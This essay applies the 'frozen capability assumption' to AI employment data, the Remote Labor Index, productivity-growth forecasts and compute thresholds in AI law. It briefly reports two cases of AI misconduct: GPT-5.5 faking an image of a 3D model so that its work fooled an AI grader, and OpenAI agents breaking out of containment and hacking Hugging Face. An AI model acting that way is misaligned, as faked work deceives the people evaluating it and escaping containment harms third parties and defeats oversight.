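Employment data from 2026 mostly reflect models that companies adopted a year or more earlier. A company might test a model in the summer of 2025, approve it for staff that winter, and plan to hire fewer graduates the following summer. The drop in hiring would first appear in payroll data around June 2026. When the tests began, a leading model such as GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. By the time anyone could read a paper about the result, horizons had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

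The lag is longer for total employment than for hiring, because a change in hiring takes years to affect a whole age group. Suppose everyone in an occupation starts at 22 and leaves the 22-to-25 group at 26. If companies permanently cut hiring by 20%, the group is 5% smaller after one year, 10% smaller after two and 20% smaller after four. A gap can keep widening for years after a single cut, even if AI has no further effect. In the ADP data, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. That could mean AI's effect is growing, or that an earlier cut in hiring is still widening the gap.

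The same arithmetic applies to a finding of no effect. If companies had cut hiring by 20% in early 2026, the group would have been only about 2% to 3% smaller by June, and a study could easily miss that. Anthropic estimated that its method could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. Its result therefore rules out a large rise in unemployment among exposed workers up to that time, but a small rise could have gone undetected, and a large one could still happen later.

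A company that expects AI to do junior work soon may stop hiring for those jobs before any model can do them. The hiring data then reflect managers' expectations, and hiring could recover if the new models turn out worse than expected.

For these reasons, extending the employment trend is no better a forecast than assuming it will stop. In the summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen leave open whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse. They plan to update the main results every month, which at least removes the publication delay.

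### The Remote Labor Index

Tests of AI on real work avoid the delay in employment data, but their results can be out of date within weeks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and trained evaluators compared the agents' work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

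In October 2025, the best agent on the index, Manus, scored 2.5%. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that "today's AI agents" fail at 97% of real remote work tasks. Dunham's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported that the top score was still only 4.17% on June 16, 2026. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who had worked on the index, told Dunham that companies should base decisions on existing proof, not "the projections we have in mind".

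Less than three weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave an initial figure of 16.1% when it covered the update on July 6. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for that model and 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about 13 months.

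Sehwag's advice was sound for a company choosing an agent that week, but poor for one deciding how many designers to employ in 2027. Sehwag did limit the claim that agents could not automate work to "as of now". The low scores also hid some progress. Mazeika and colleagues compared the agents' work with each other's and found steady improvement, even though clients would have rejected nearly all of it. When scores are close to zero, such comparisons can show improvement before the success rate does.

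For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents stronger software, more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. The center did not rerun its older models with all of these changes, so the July increase reflects both better models and better elicitation. A company that hires an agent benefits from both, but an analyst who attributes the whole increase to the models will overestimate how fast they are improving.

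The frozen capability assumption also affected a grading tool described in the update. The center had calibrated its AI judge on earlier models, whose work human evaluators accepted 3.3% of the time. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, because the newer models' work looked better than it was. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. Anyone who uses AI to grade AI should therefore check the grader against people again whenever the models being graded change.

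### What the index leaves out

A score of 41.3% applies only to the projects tested and is not the share of remote jobs that AI can do. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labor or contact with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Most employees spend part of their time on work of these kinds. The projects also come with complete instructions, although working out what a client wants can be a large part of the job.

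The evaluators could compare the AI's work with a finished professional version, which a client would not have. A client who accepts 41.3% of an agent's projects first has to identify the other 58.7%, which takes time and often expertise. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project in the July tests, each accepted project would have cost about $950, several times the median price of a human freelancer. Falling prices and higher success rates both reduce that figure, so it would be a mistake to treat it as fixed.

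Demand for freelancers can fall even when AI agents score poorly. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Siddiq and Zhang on 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, although the best agents could still complete fewer than one project in twenty. Even without an agent that can finish a whole project, clients can spend less on freelancers by using a chatbot for part of the work or hiring someone cheaper who uses one. Siddiq and Zhang found that a freelancer's education, work history and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, while the hourly rate became more predictive.

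AI can also create demand that the index does not measure. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. A forecast of freelance employment needs evidence about both this demand and what agents can do.

The table lists how an analyst can use each kind of study in a forecast for the next five years.

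| Kind of study | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Which occupations to watch first, if the ranking still holds | How many jobs will disappear, or that tasks rated out of reach will stay there |
| Randomized trials of AI tools | A reliable starting point for specific tools, users and dates | The size or direction of the effect of later tools |
| Employment data | Which workers have already fallen behind, and a baseline for later changes | Whether a gap will grow, or that workers without one are safe |
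| Tests on whole projects | How quickly AI is improving at the kinds of work tested | When companies will adopt it, or what will happen to employment and pay |

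## Reworking forecasts of economic growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the most cautious growth forecasts that use exposure scores. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. American TFP normally grows by about 1% a year, so a 0.66% gain equals roughly eight months of normal growth.

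The estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. In an efficient economy, making one activity slightly cheaper raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If an activity makes up 5% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5%. For AI, the formula is

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving

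and Acemoglu's values are 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, which comes to 0.0066.

### Where the three numbers came from

The exposed share comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so it reflects what GPT-4 and software built around it seemed able to do in 2023.

The profitable share is the part of exposed work for which AI would cost less than paying people. Acemoglu's estimate of it comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and others on computer vision, the software that interprets images. The study found that, at the costs of the time, automation would pay off for only 23% of the wages paid for suitable visual tasks. Acemoglu applied this figure to all exposed work over the following ten years.

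The estimate of cost savings is based on two early experiments, one in which people wrote documents with ChatGPT and another in which customer service agents used an assistant built on GPT-3. The average saving in labor costs was 27%. Since labor makes up a little over half the cost of the affected work, the total saving is 14.4%.

All three numbers depend on something about AI that the calculation holds fixed. The exposed share depends on the kinds of work AI can do, the cost saving on how much it helps, and the profitable share on its price, which has been falling fast. The calculation gives companies ten years to adopt AI, but the AI they adopt stays at roughly its 2023 level. The 0.66% is therefore an upper limit only if capability and prices stay where they were.

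Acemoglu acknowledges much of this. He says in the abstract that the calculation uses existing estimates, and that the formula applies as long as AI works through savings on individual tasks. The forecast also covers only ten years, and Acemoglu does not rule out larger effects later, for instance through scientific discovery. He thinks the estimate could be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while much other work depends on context and has no clear measure of success. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%.

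### Changing the inputs

The table below keeps the formula and changes one more input in each row. The new values are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumption | Exposed share | Profitable share | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.144 | 0.66% |
| AI pays off for more tasks | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.144 | 1.7% |
| AI can also do more kinds of work | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.144 | 3.5% |
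| AI also saves more on each task | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 6.0% |

Each input should be the value an analyst expects at the end of the decade, because the formula gives the difference that AI will have made by then. The result in the last row is nine times that in the first, although no input tripled. The last row is still a demanding case, because a total saving of 0.25 means that AI cuts labor costs by about 47%.

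The formula can also be used to look for a flip point. Suppose the conclusion is that AI will do less for productivity than computers did in the late 1990s. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites an estimate that the IT boom added about 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which would have come to roughly 6.5% over ten years. No single input can bring Acemoglu's result to that level, so the conclusion fails only if several inputs rise together. The gain would be 2.9% if AI were profitable for every exposed task, 3.3% if all work were exposed, and about 2.5% if AI removed the entire labor cost of the affected tasks.

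They may well do so, because a better model can usually handle more kinds of work, save more time and make fewer mistakes that someone has to fix. The profitable share also depends on laws, customers and how companies organize their work, so it could lag behind the other two.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and services. This usually makes the estimate too low. However, Acemoglu warns that some new uses of AI, such as online manipulation, could raise measured output while making people worse off.

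Hulten's theorem is also exact only for small changes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model. In the paper's most extreme scenario, the simple formula gives a TFP gain of about 15% by 2030 and the full model gives 13.4%. The formula overshoots because spending shifts toward the work that AI has not made cheaper. Reading the TFP gain as the gain in GDP would be a more serious mistake. GDP rises by 32% in the same scenario, because AI also leads companies to invest in much more capital.

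The third omission is research. Making existing work cheaper raises productivity once, but faster invention can keep raising it every year. In a 2023 essay, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated that AI could make cognitive workers 30% more productive. Since cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, that gives a one-time gain of 18%. They added one percentage point of growth a year for faster innovation.

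Korinek and colleagues now find a much smaller effect in the near term. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks still limit research and additional discoveries take decades to accumulate. They call this a likely lower bound. Their model leaves out research that improves AI itself, the feedback that people who expect explosive growth consider most important.

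### The same inputs in later forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarizes 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Several reuse Acemoglu's framework, and some reuse his numbers.

In an IMF study of Europe, Misch and others reused an exposed share of 19.9%, an adoption rate of 23% and labor savings of 27%. They also tried scenarios based on other evidence about which tasks AI can do. Their preferred estimate is a productivity gain of about 1% over five years. They chose five years instead of ten because the framework does not capture longer-term transformation. The shorter period is sensible with fixed inputs because they have less time to go out of date.

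A study for the European Central Bank by Bergeaud and others kept the framework but re-estimated the exposed share of tasks by having GPT-4 rate 16,937 tasks in 220 occupations. It still treated that share as fixed. It estimated a gain of about 3.5% for the euro area over ten years, or 2.9% after adjusting for how well prepared each country is.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, keeps the 23% profitable share but lets labor savings grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades. The part of GDP that AI affects also rises, from about 10% to perhaps 15% within two decades. The group still forecasts a GDP gain of only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, because it assumes that adoption follows the pace of earlier technologies and because raising labor savings from 25% to 40% multiplies the result by only 1.6.

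That increase may be too slow. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios in mid-2026 with savings equivalent to 26% to 36% of the cost of a task, based on trials and results from leading companies. If those results are typical, part of the improvement that Penn Wharton spread over decades has already happened.

Penn Wharton's 1.5% is easy to confuse with a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast. The bank estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points to labor productivity growth every year for ten years, once businesses had widely adopted it. Over the decade, that adds up to about ten times Penn Wharton's figure.

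### A tenfold difference without better AI

A paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel shows that frozen capability only partly explains why some forecasts are so low. They used the same formula as Acemoglu in the same year, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year. That is about 7% over ten years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%.

According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they relied on estimates of what GPT-4 could do with additional software around it and did not assume better models. They read the research on exposure, adoption and savings differently, and these three inputs are multiplied together. If each is a little over twice as large, the result is ten times as large. Their estimate is even higher than the one in the last row of the table, which assumed considerable growth in capability.

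Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. If AI follows the digital wave of the late 1990s and early 2000s in the United States, it would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it follows the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it would add about 1.3. This method doesn't require exposure scores, but the result depends on which earlier technology is used for comparison.

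### Cunningham's comparison

The forecasts in Cunningham's list range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of additional growth a year. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because some refer to TFP, some to labor productivity and others to the output of a country or the world. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to convert them into gains in labor productivity, so a labor productivity forecast can look 50% higher than an equivalent TFP forecast.

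The forecasts are not fully independent either. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements reports that AI could raise GDP by almost 30% after ten years, but it assumes productivity growth of 1.5 points a year, based partly on the Goldman Sachs forecast. The paper shows how such a gain would spread through the economy. Treating it as additional evidence for the 1.5 points would count the same estimate twice.

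Cunningham, quoted in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, attributes the wide range of forecasts to disagreement that "is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters mostly agree on how quickly companies adopt AI and how well it can replace human work, but differ on how capable it will become.

This fits the two ends of the list, where Acemoglu's low forecast assumes roughly the AI of 2023 and the highest forecasts assume that AI will eventually do nearly everything. It fits the middle less well, where Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's differ tenfold even though they assume much the same AI.

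### Models in which capability can change

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, turn Acemoglu's fixed inputs into paths that change over time. To a first approximation, their formula is

TFP gain = labor share of income × affected share × diffusion × gain per task

The affected share is the part of the economy's work that AI could take on or speed up, and diffusion is how often people use it for that work. The mid-2026 estimates are 14% for the affected share and 10% for diffusion. Of the three scenarios for 2030, the middle one gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

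| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share of work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the modest scenario has a TFP gain of 0.7% by 2030, about as much as Acemoglu expected over ten years. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other occupations are 33.6% higher, because AI does not do that work and demand for it rises.

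The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for them. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. The median answers produce results close to the substantial scenario. These answers show what the public expects but are weak evidence about which scenario will happen.

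The formula multiplies capability by diffusion, so an analyst who lets only one of them grow can still be far off. If the affected share and the gain per task come from the extreme scenario but the diffusion rate comes from the modest one, the TFP gain is about 5%, a third of the gain in the extreme scenario. AI could therefore become extremely capable by 2030 and still have a moderate effect on the economy that year.

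Korinek and colleagues chose the 20%, 30% and 50% for the affected share to span the range of the old exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Capability therefore grows in the model, but within limits based on ratings that people and GPT-4 made in 2023. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. A version that ran to 2040 would need to drop both restrictions.

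Epoch AI's GATE model calculates capability instead of taking it as an input. As Cunningham describes it, investment pays for computing power, computing power determines which tasks AI can automate, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. The computing needed to train a given AI system also halves every 9 to 16 months. With its default settings, the model projects that the world economy will be growing by 30% a year by 2035.

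That figure depends heavily on an assumption about investment. GATE assumes a single planner who invests whatever amount is best for households in the long run, which for 2025 is about $25 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made $448 billion in capital investments that year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The planner would have spent more than fifty times as much. Real companies have to borrow the money, find the electricity and accept that the investment may fail.

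The results also vary a lot with the settings. Cunningham quotes growth of more than 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, but elsewhere quotes 12% when it has automated 40%. Erdil, the lead author, does not expect growth to average 30% in the United States over the next ten years. GATE is most useful for showing how investment and capability could reinforce each other, and its 30% figure is a poor basis for a budget or a hiring plan.

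### Weak links

Charles Jones, who also worked on the September scenarios, and fellow economist Christopher Tonetti offer a reason to expect slower growth even if AI automates a great deal. They argue that the whole economy faces the kind of limit that Demirer and colleagues found in software. As AI speeds up some tasks, output depends increasingly on the tasks that people still do, the "weak links", and people's productivity grows slowly.

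The lower the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the stronger this effect is. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value. At 0.5, a simplified economy follows this formula:

output = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s)/H)

Here s is the share of tasks that AI performs, A is how much of that work gets done compared with today, and H is the same ratio for the work that people do. If AI takes over half of all tasks and does ten times as much of them, output rises by 82%. Even if AI did an unlimited amount of them, output would only double.

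AI can therefore raise output more by learning new tasks than by getting better at those it already does. If AI goes from doing ten times today's amount of the same half of tasks to doing an unlimited amount, output rises by only 10%. If it then learns another tenth of all tasks, output rises by a further 25%. A forecast that lets AI improve only at tasks it already does is almost bound to show slow growth, because the remaining weak links are the tasks the analyst assumed AI would never learn.

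The doubling also assumes that people whose tasks AI has taken over do nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining half of the work and were equally good at it, twice as much of that work would get done and output would quadruple. The real result should lie in between, because people need time to change occupations and some never do.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* raises another objection to the model by Jones and Tonetti, in which either a machine or a person does each task. In practice, people often do a task together with AI, so better AI could also make them faster at the bottleneck tasks. The essay grants that suggesting this change is much easier than building a model that includes it.

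Estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one. If it is above one, more automated work can largely make up for the work that isn't automated, and the weak links no longer matter much. Even at 0.5, the weak links do not rule out a sudden acceleration, since the extreme scenario uses that value and still has growth of 15.4%. But they do mean that automating a fixed set of tasks gives a large one-time gain, after which growth stays fast only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

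### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, with other economists, asked specialists about capability and growth separately. Their survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three levels of AI that might exist by 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
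- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, the 69 economists gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, so they considered moderate or rapid progress more likely than not. But their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5% for both 2025 to 2029 and the late 2040s, barely above the 2.4% of the five years before 2025.

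The economists surveyed also forecast growth under each scenario. Their medians for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives almost exactly 2.5%, so their overall forecast does account for growth in capability, but they expect the effect to be limited. Under rapid progress, they forecast growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, similar to some periods after the Second World War. The survey's AI experts, from companies and policy organizations, forecast 5.3%.

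Eight of the nine other forecasts that the survey lists for 2025 to 2029, mostly from public institutions and banks, are between 1.9% and 2.1%. That is close to what the economists expect if AI progress is slow. Forecasters can arrive at 2% for many reasons, but anyone who uses one of these figures as a baseline should check how much AI progress it includes.

The economists' 3.3% is far below the 15.4% in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, even though the survey's rapid scenario describes more capable AI, including robots. Part of the gap arises because the 15.4% is for the scenario's final year alone, while the 3.3% is a five-year average. Averaged over five years, growth in the extreme scenario is a little under 8% a year, still more than twice the economists' figure.

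The rest seems to be about how people will use AI. With rapid progress, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in about 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. If AI raised productivity in those additional hours by as much as in the modest scenario, TFP growth would be about 0.75 points a year higher. That is close to the 0.8 points that economists add to their forecast when they assume rapid progress. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work and more than doubles productivity on it. The economists' forecast is therefore consistent with very capable AI that people mostly use for modest gains.

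Their most common explanation was that diffusion takes time, as it did with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

The survey also tested Cunningham's explanation directly. The researchers combined the economists' forecasts for GDP growth in 2030 and divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts:

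| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about the level of AI | 0.3% |

The second and fourth rows show the disagreements. About 98% of the disagreement was over what AI would do to growth and 2% was over how capable it would be. The pattern was even stronger for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, where the two parts were 39.7% and 0.2%. This is the opposite of what Cunningham concluded.

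The method probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers did not ask for a full range of outcomes under slow and moderate progress, so they had to treat the two as a single scenario. As a result, an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress count as disagreeing about the economy. Rapid progress is also a broad category, and two people who read the same description can imagine quite different systems.

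These problems are unlikely to reverse the result. The median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 percentage points apart. For rapid progress alone, the middle half of the economists' forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

The two findings can also both be true, because they describe different groups. Cunningham compared published forecasts, which include models with near-total automation. The survey compared economists with one another and may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. It also prominently displayed historical data, which could have drawn everyone's answers toward past growth rates.

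The survey's probabilities for AI progress are already dated. By November 2026, METR's time horizon was 27 hours, longer than the day-long programming jobs in the slow scenario, at least for well-specified tasks. But revising those probabilities might not change the growth forecasts much. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made about the same economic forecasts. An analyst who wants to change an economist's mind about growth will usually need evidence about adoption and savings in real companies rather than another benchmark result, because the two may already agree about AI progress.

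## Setting compute thresholds in law

Several AI laws place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a threshold amount of compute to train. Economists can revise a growth forecast whenever the evidence changes, but a threshold in a statute stays in force until someone amends it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP when no model on the market had reached it. Three American states have since written the same threshold into law, while the European Union chose 10²⁵ FLOP. The table is based on *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank.

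| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", but the developer can try to rebut this |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model, with the strictest rules only for developers that have at least $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same approach as California since amendments in March 2026 |
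| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same approach as California |

All four laws address very large harms. The state laws cover mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the EU's code of practice for developers focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as built around transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks (documents explaining how a company manages such risks).

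A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross a threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU threshold after about 17 trillion tokens and the American one after about 167 trillion.

### A fixed relation between compute and danger

Lawmakers chose training compute because larger training runs had produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP relies on the frozen capability assumption that this amount of compute will keep producing about the same level of danger. That assumption can fail even if nobody trains a larger model.

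Algorithmic efficiency is the simplest way for it to fail. Better training methods and better data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. The table applies this to a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. The two rates are illustrations, chosen to show how much depends on them.

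| Year | 3-fold gain a year | 10-fold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

At either rate, a developer could reach that capability in 2026 without crossing even the EU threshold. Models just under the American threshold would also be more capable than in 2023. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would match a 2023 model trained with 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the lower rate, or 10²⁹ FLOP at the higher one.

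Real progress is less regular than the formula. A method that saves a lot of compute on programming may save little on biology, and some methods help only in large training runs. An analyst also can't use Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, because that figure covers the cost of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper.

Post-training similarly weakens the relation between compute and capability. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but an operation spent on post-training can add much more capability than one spent on pretraining. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 improved performance as much as at least a fivefold increase in training compute would, and they typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. If a developer applies a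 fivefold enhancement of this kind to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model performs as if it had been trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ on the tasks the enhancement helps with. That is well over the American threshold, but the model's official count rises to 3.03 × 10²⁵ at most.

Thresholds based on training compute do not count inference compute, which a model uses each time it runs. More reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than half without changing its training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift toward inference compute would derail regulation based on training compute. One reason is that a model's capability would then depend partly on the user's budget. A criminal group with a thousand dollars and a government with a hundred million could get very different abilities from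 the same model, but its legal status would be the same for both.

Developers can also start from a model that someone else has already trained. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the EU threshold and a four-hundredth of the American one. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but it can be far stronger than a model trained from scratch with the same compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and set a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's language.

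*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses several techniques related to distillation: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a small model into a larger one, and spending extra compute on inference. Lawmakers can close part of the gap by adding the compute of the original training run to that of later changes, as SB 53 does when a developer modifies an earlier model. Distillation is harder to cover because the student model has new parameters and its own training run. A recital in the EU Act helps a little by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which could include compute the teacher model uses to produce data for the student.

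### Too many models and too few

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The center objects that lawmakers meant to cover a handful of systems but will end up covering a couple of hundred. Developers would then pay for audits, reports and risk plans for models that pose no catastrophic risk, and regulators would have less time for the few that do.

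Two hundred models could involve fewer than two hundred heavily regulated companies, because one developer can release many models and SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to large developers. The projection may also be too high, because most leading companies keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. In December 2026, one of those companies said that the estimates for its own models had been substantially wrong.

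On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many had taken considerably less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026, a Chinese news report). McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), so these models were under the threshold even with reinforcement learning counted.

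The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is compatible with the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that Opus 5.5 did too. If even one did, Anthropic would count as a frontier developer under SB 53, but its smaller models would still fall outside the definition of a frontier model. The disclosure therefore shows that the law can fail to cover individual models that were among the best in the world when they came out, but not that it fails to cover Anthropic.

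McCandlish concluded that regulators should look beyond the size of a single training run to what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A company that asks for a rule likely to cover more of its own models is somewhat more credible than one that asks for an exemption, though it can also afford the paperwork more easily than a small rival can.

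McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for a gap that appeared in 2026, after OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But the law also requires reports only for certain kinds of harm, such as death or injury, so lowering the compute threshold might not have made this incident reportable.

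The disclosure also matters for international agreements. Some proposals would have governments monitor every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN describes one, called Plan A, which would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the grounds that nobody could use them without a monitored cluster. If frontier training takes less compute than the plan's designers thought, secret projects become easier to hide. Nesov replies that this depends on which capability is dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a copy would still need 10²⁶ FLOP. Those numbers are guesses, but they show why a monitoring plan needs a regularly updated estimate of efficiency gains.

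### Which way the threshold should move

These two complaints require opposite changes. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone carry out a particular attack has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Lawmakers in 2023 could avoid this choice because the most advanced models were also the only ones that seemed close to dangerous. Three years later, some models far behind the frontier can do things that worried people in 2023.

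The second aim does not require lowering the threshold by the full efficiency gain every year, because defenses also improve. A model that can exploit the software flaws of 2023 is less dangerous once people have fixed them. Defenses against biological weapons, which depend on vaccines, laboratories and hospitals, improve much more slowly. A single compute threshold for all these risks will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

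An analyst evaluating a threshold should therefore first identify the law's aim. The name "frontier model" suggests the first aim, while definitions based on mass casualties or billion-dollar damage suggest the second. The American laws contain both, which helps explain why critics can call the same threshold both too low and too high.

### Ways to update a threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so its drafters did not assume that the relation between compute and capability would stay fixed.

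The Commission has been slow to use this power. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ in late August, after the rules for these models had become enforceable. Companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it could be made against an update in any year.

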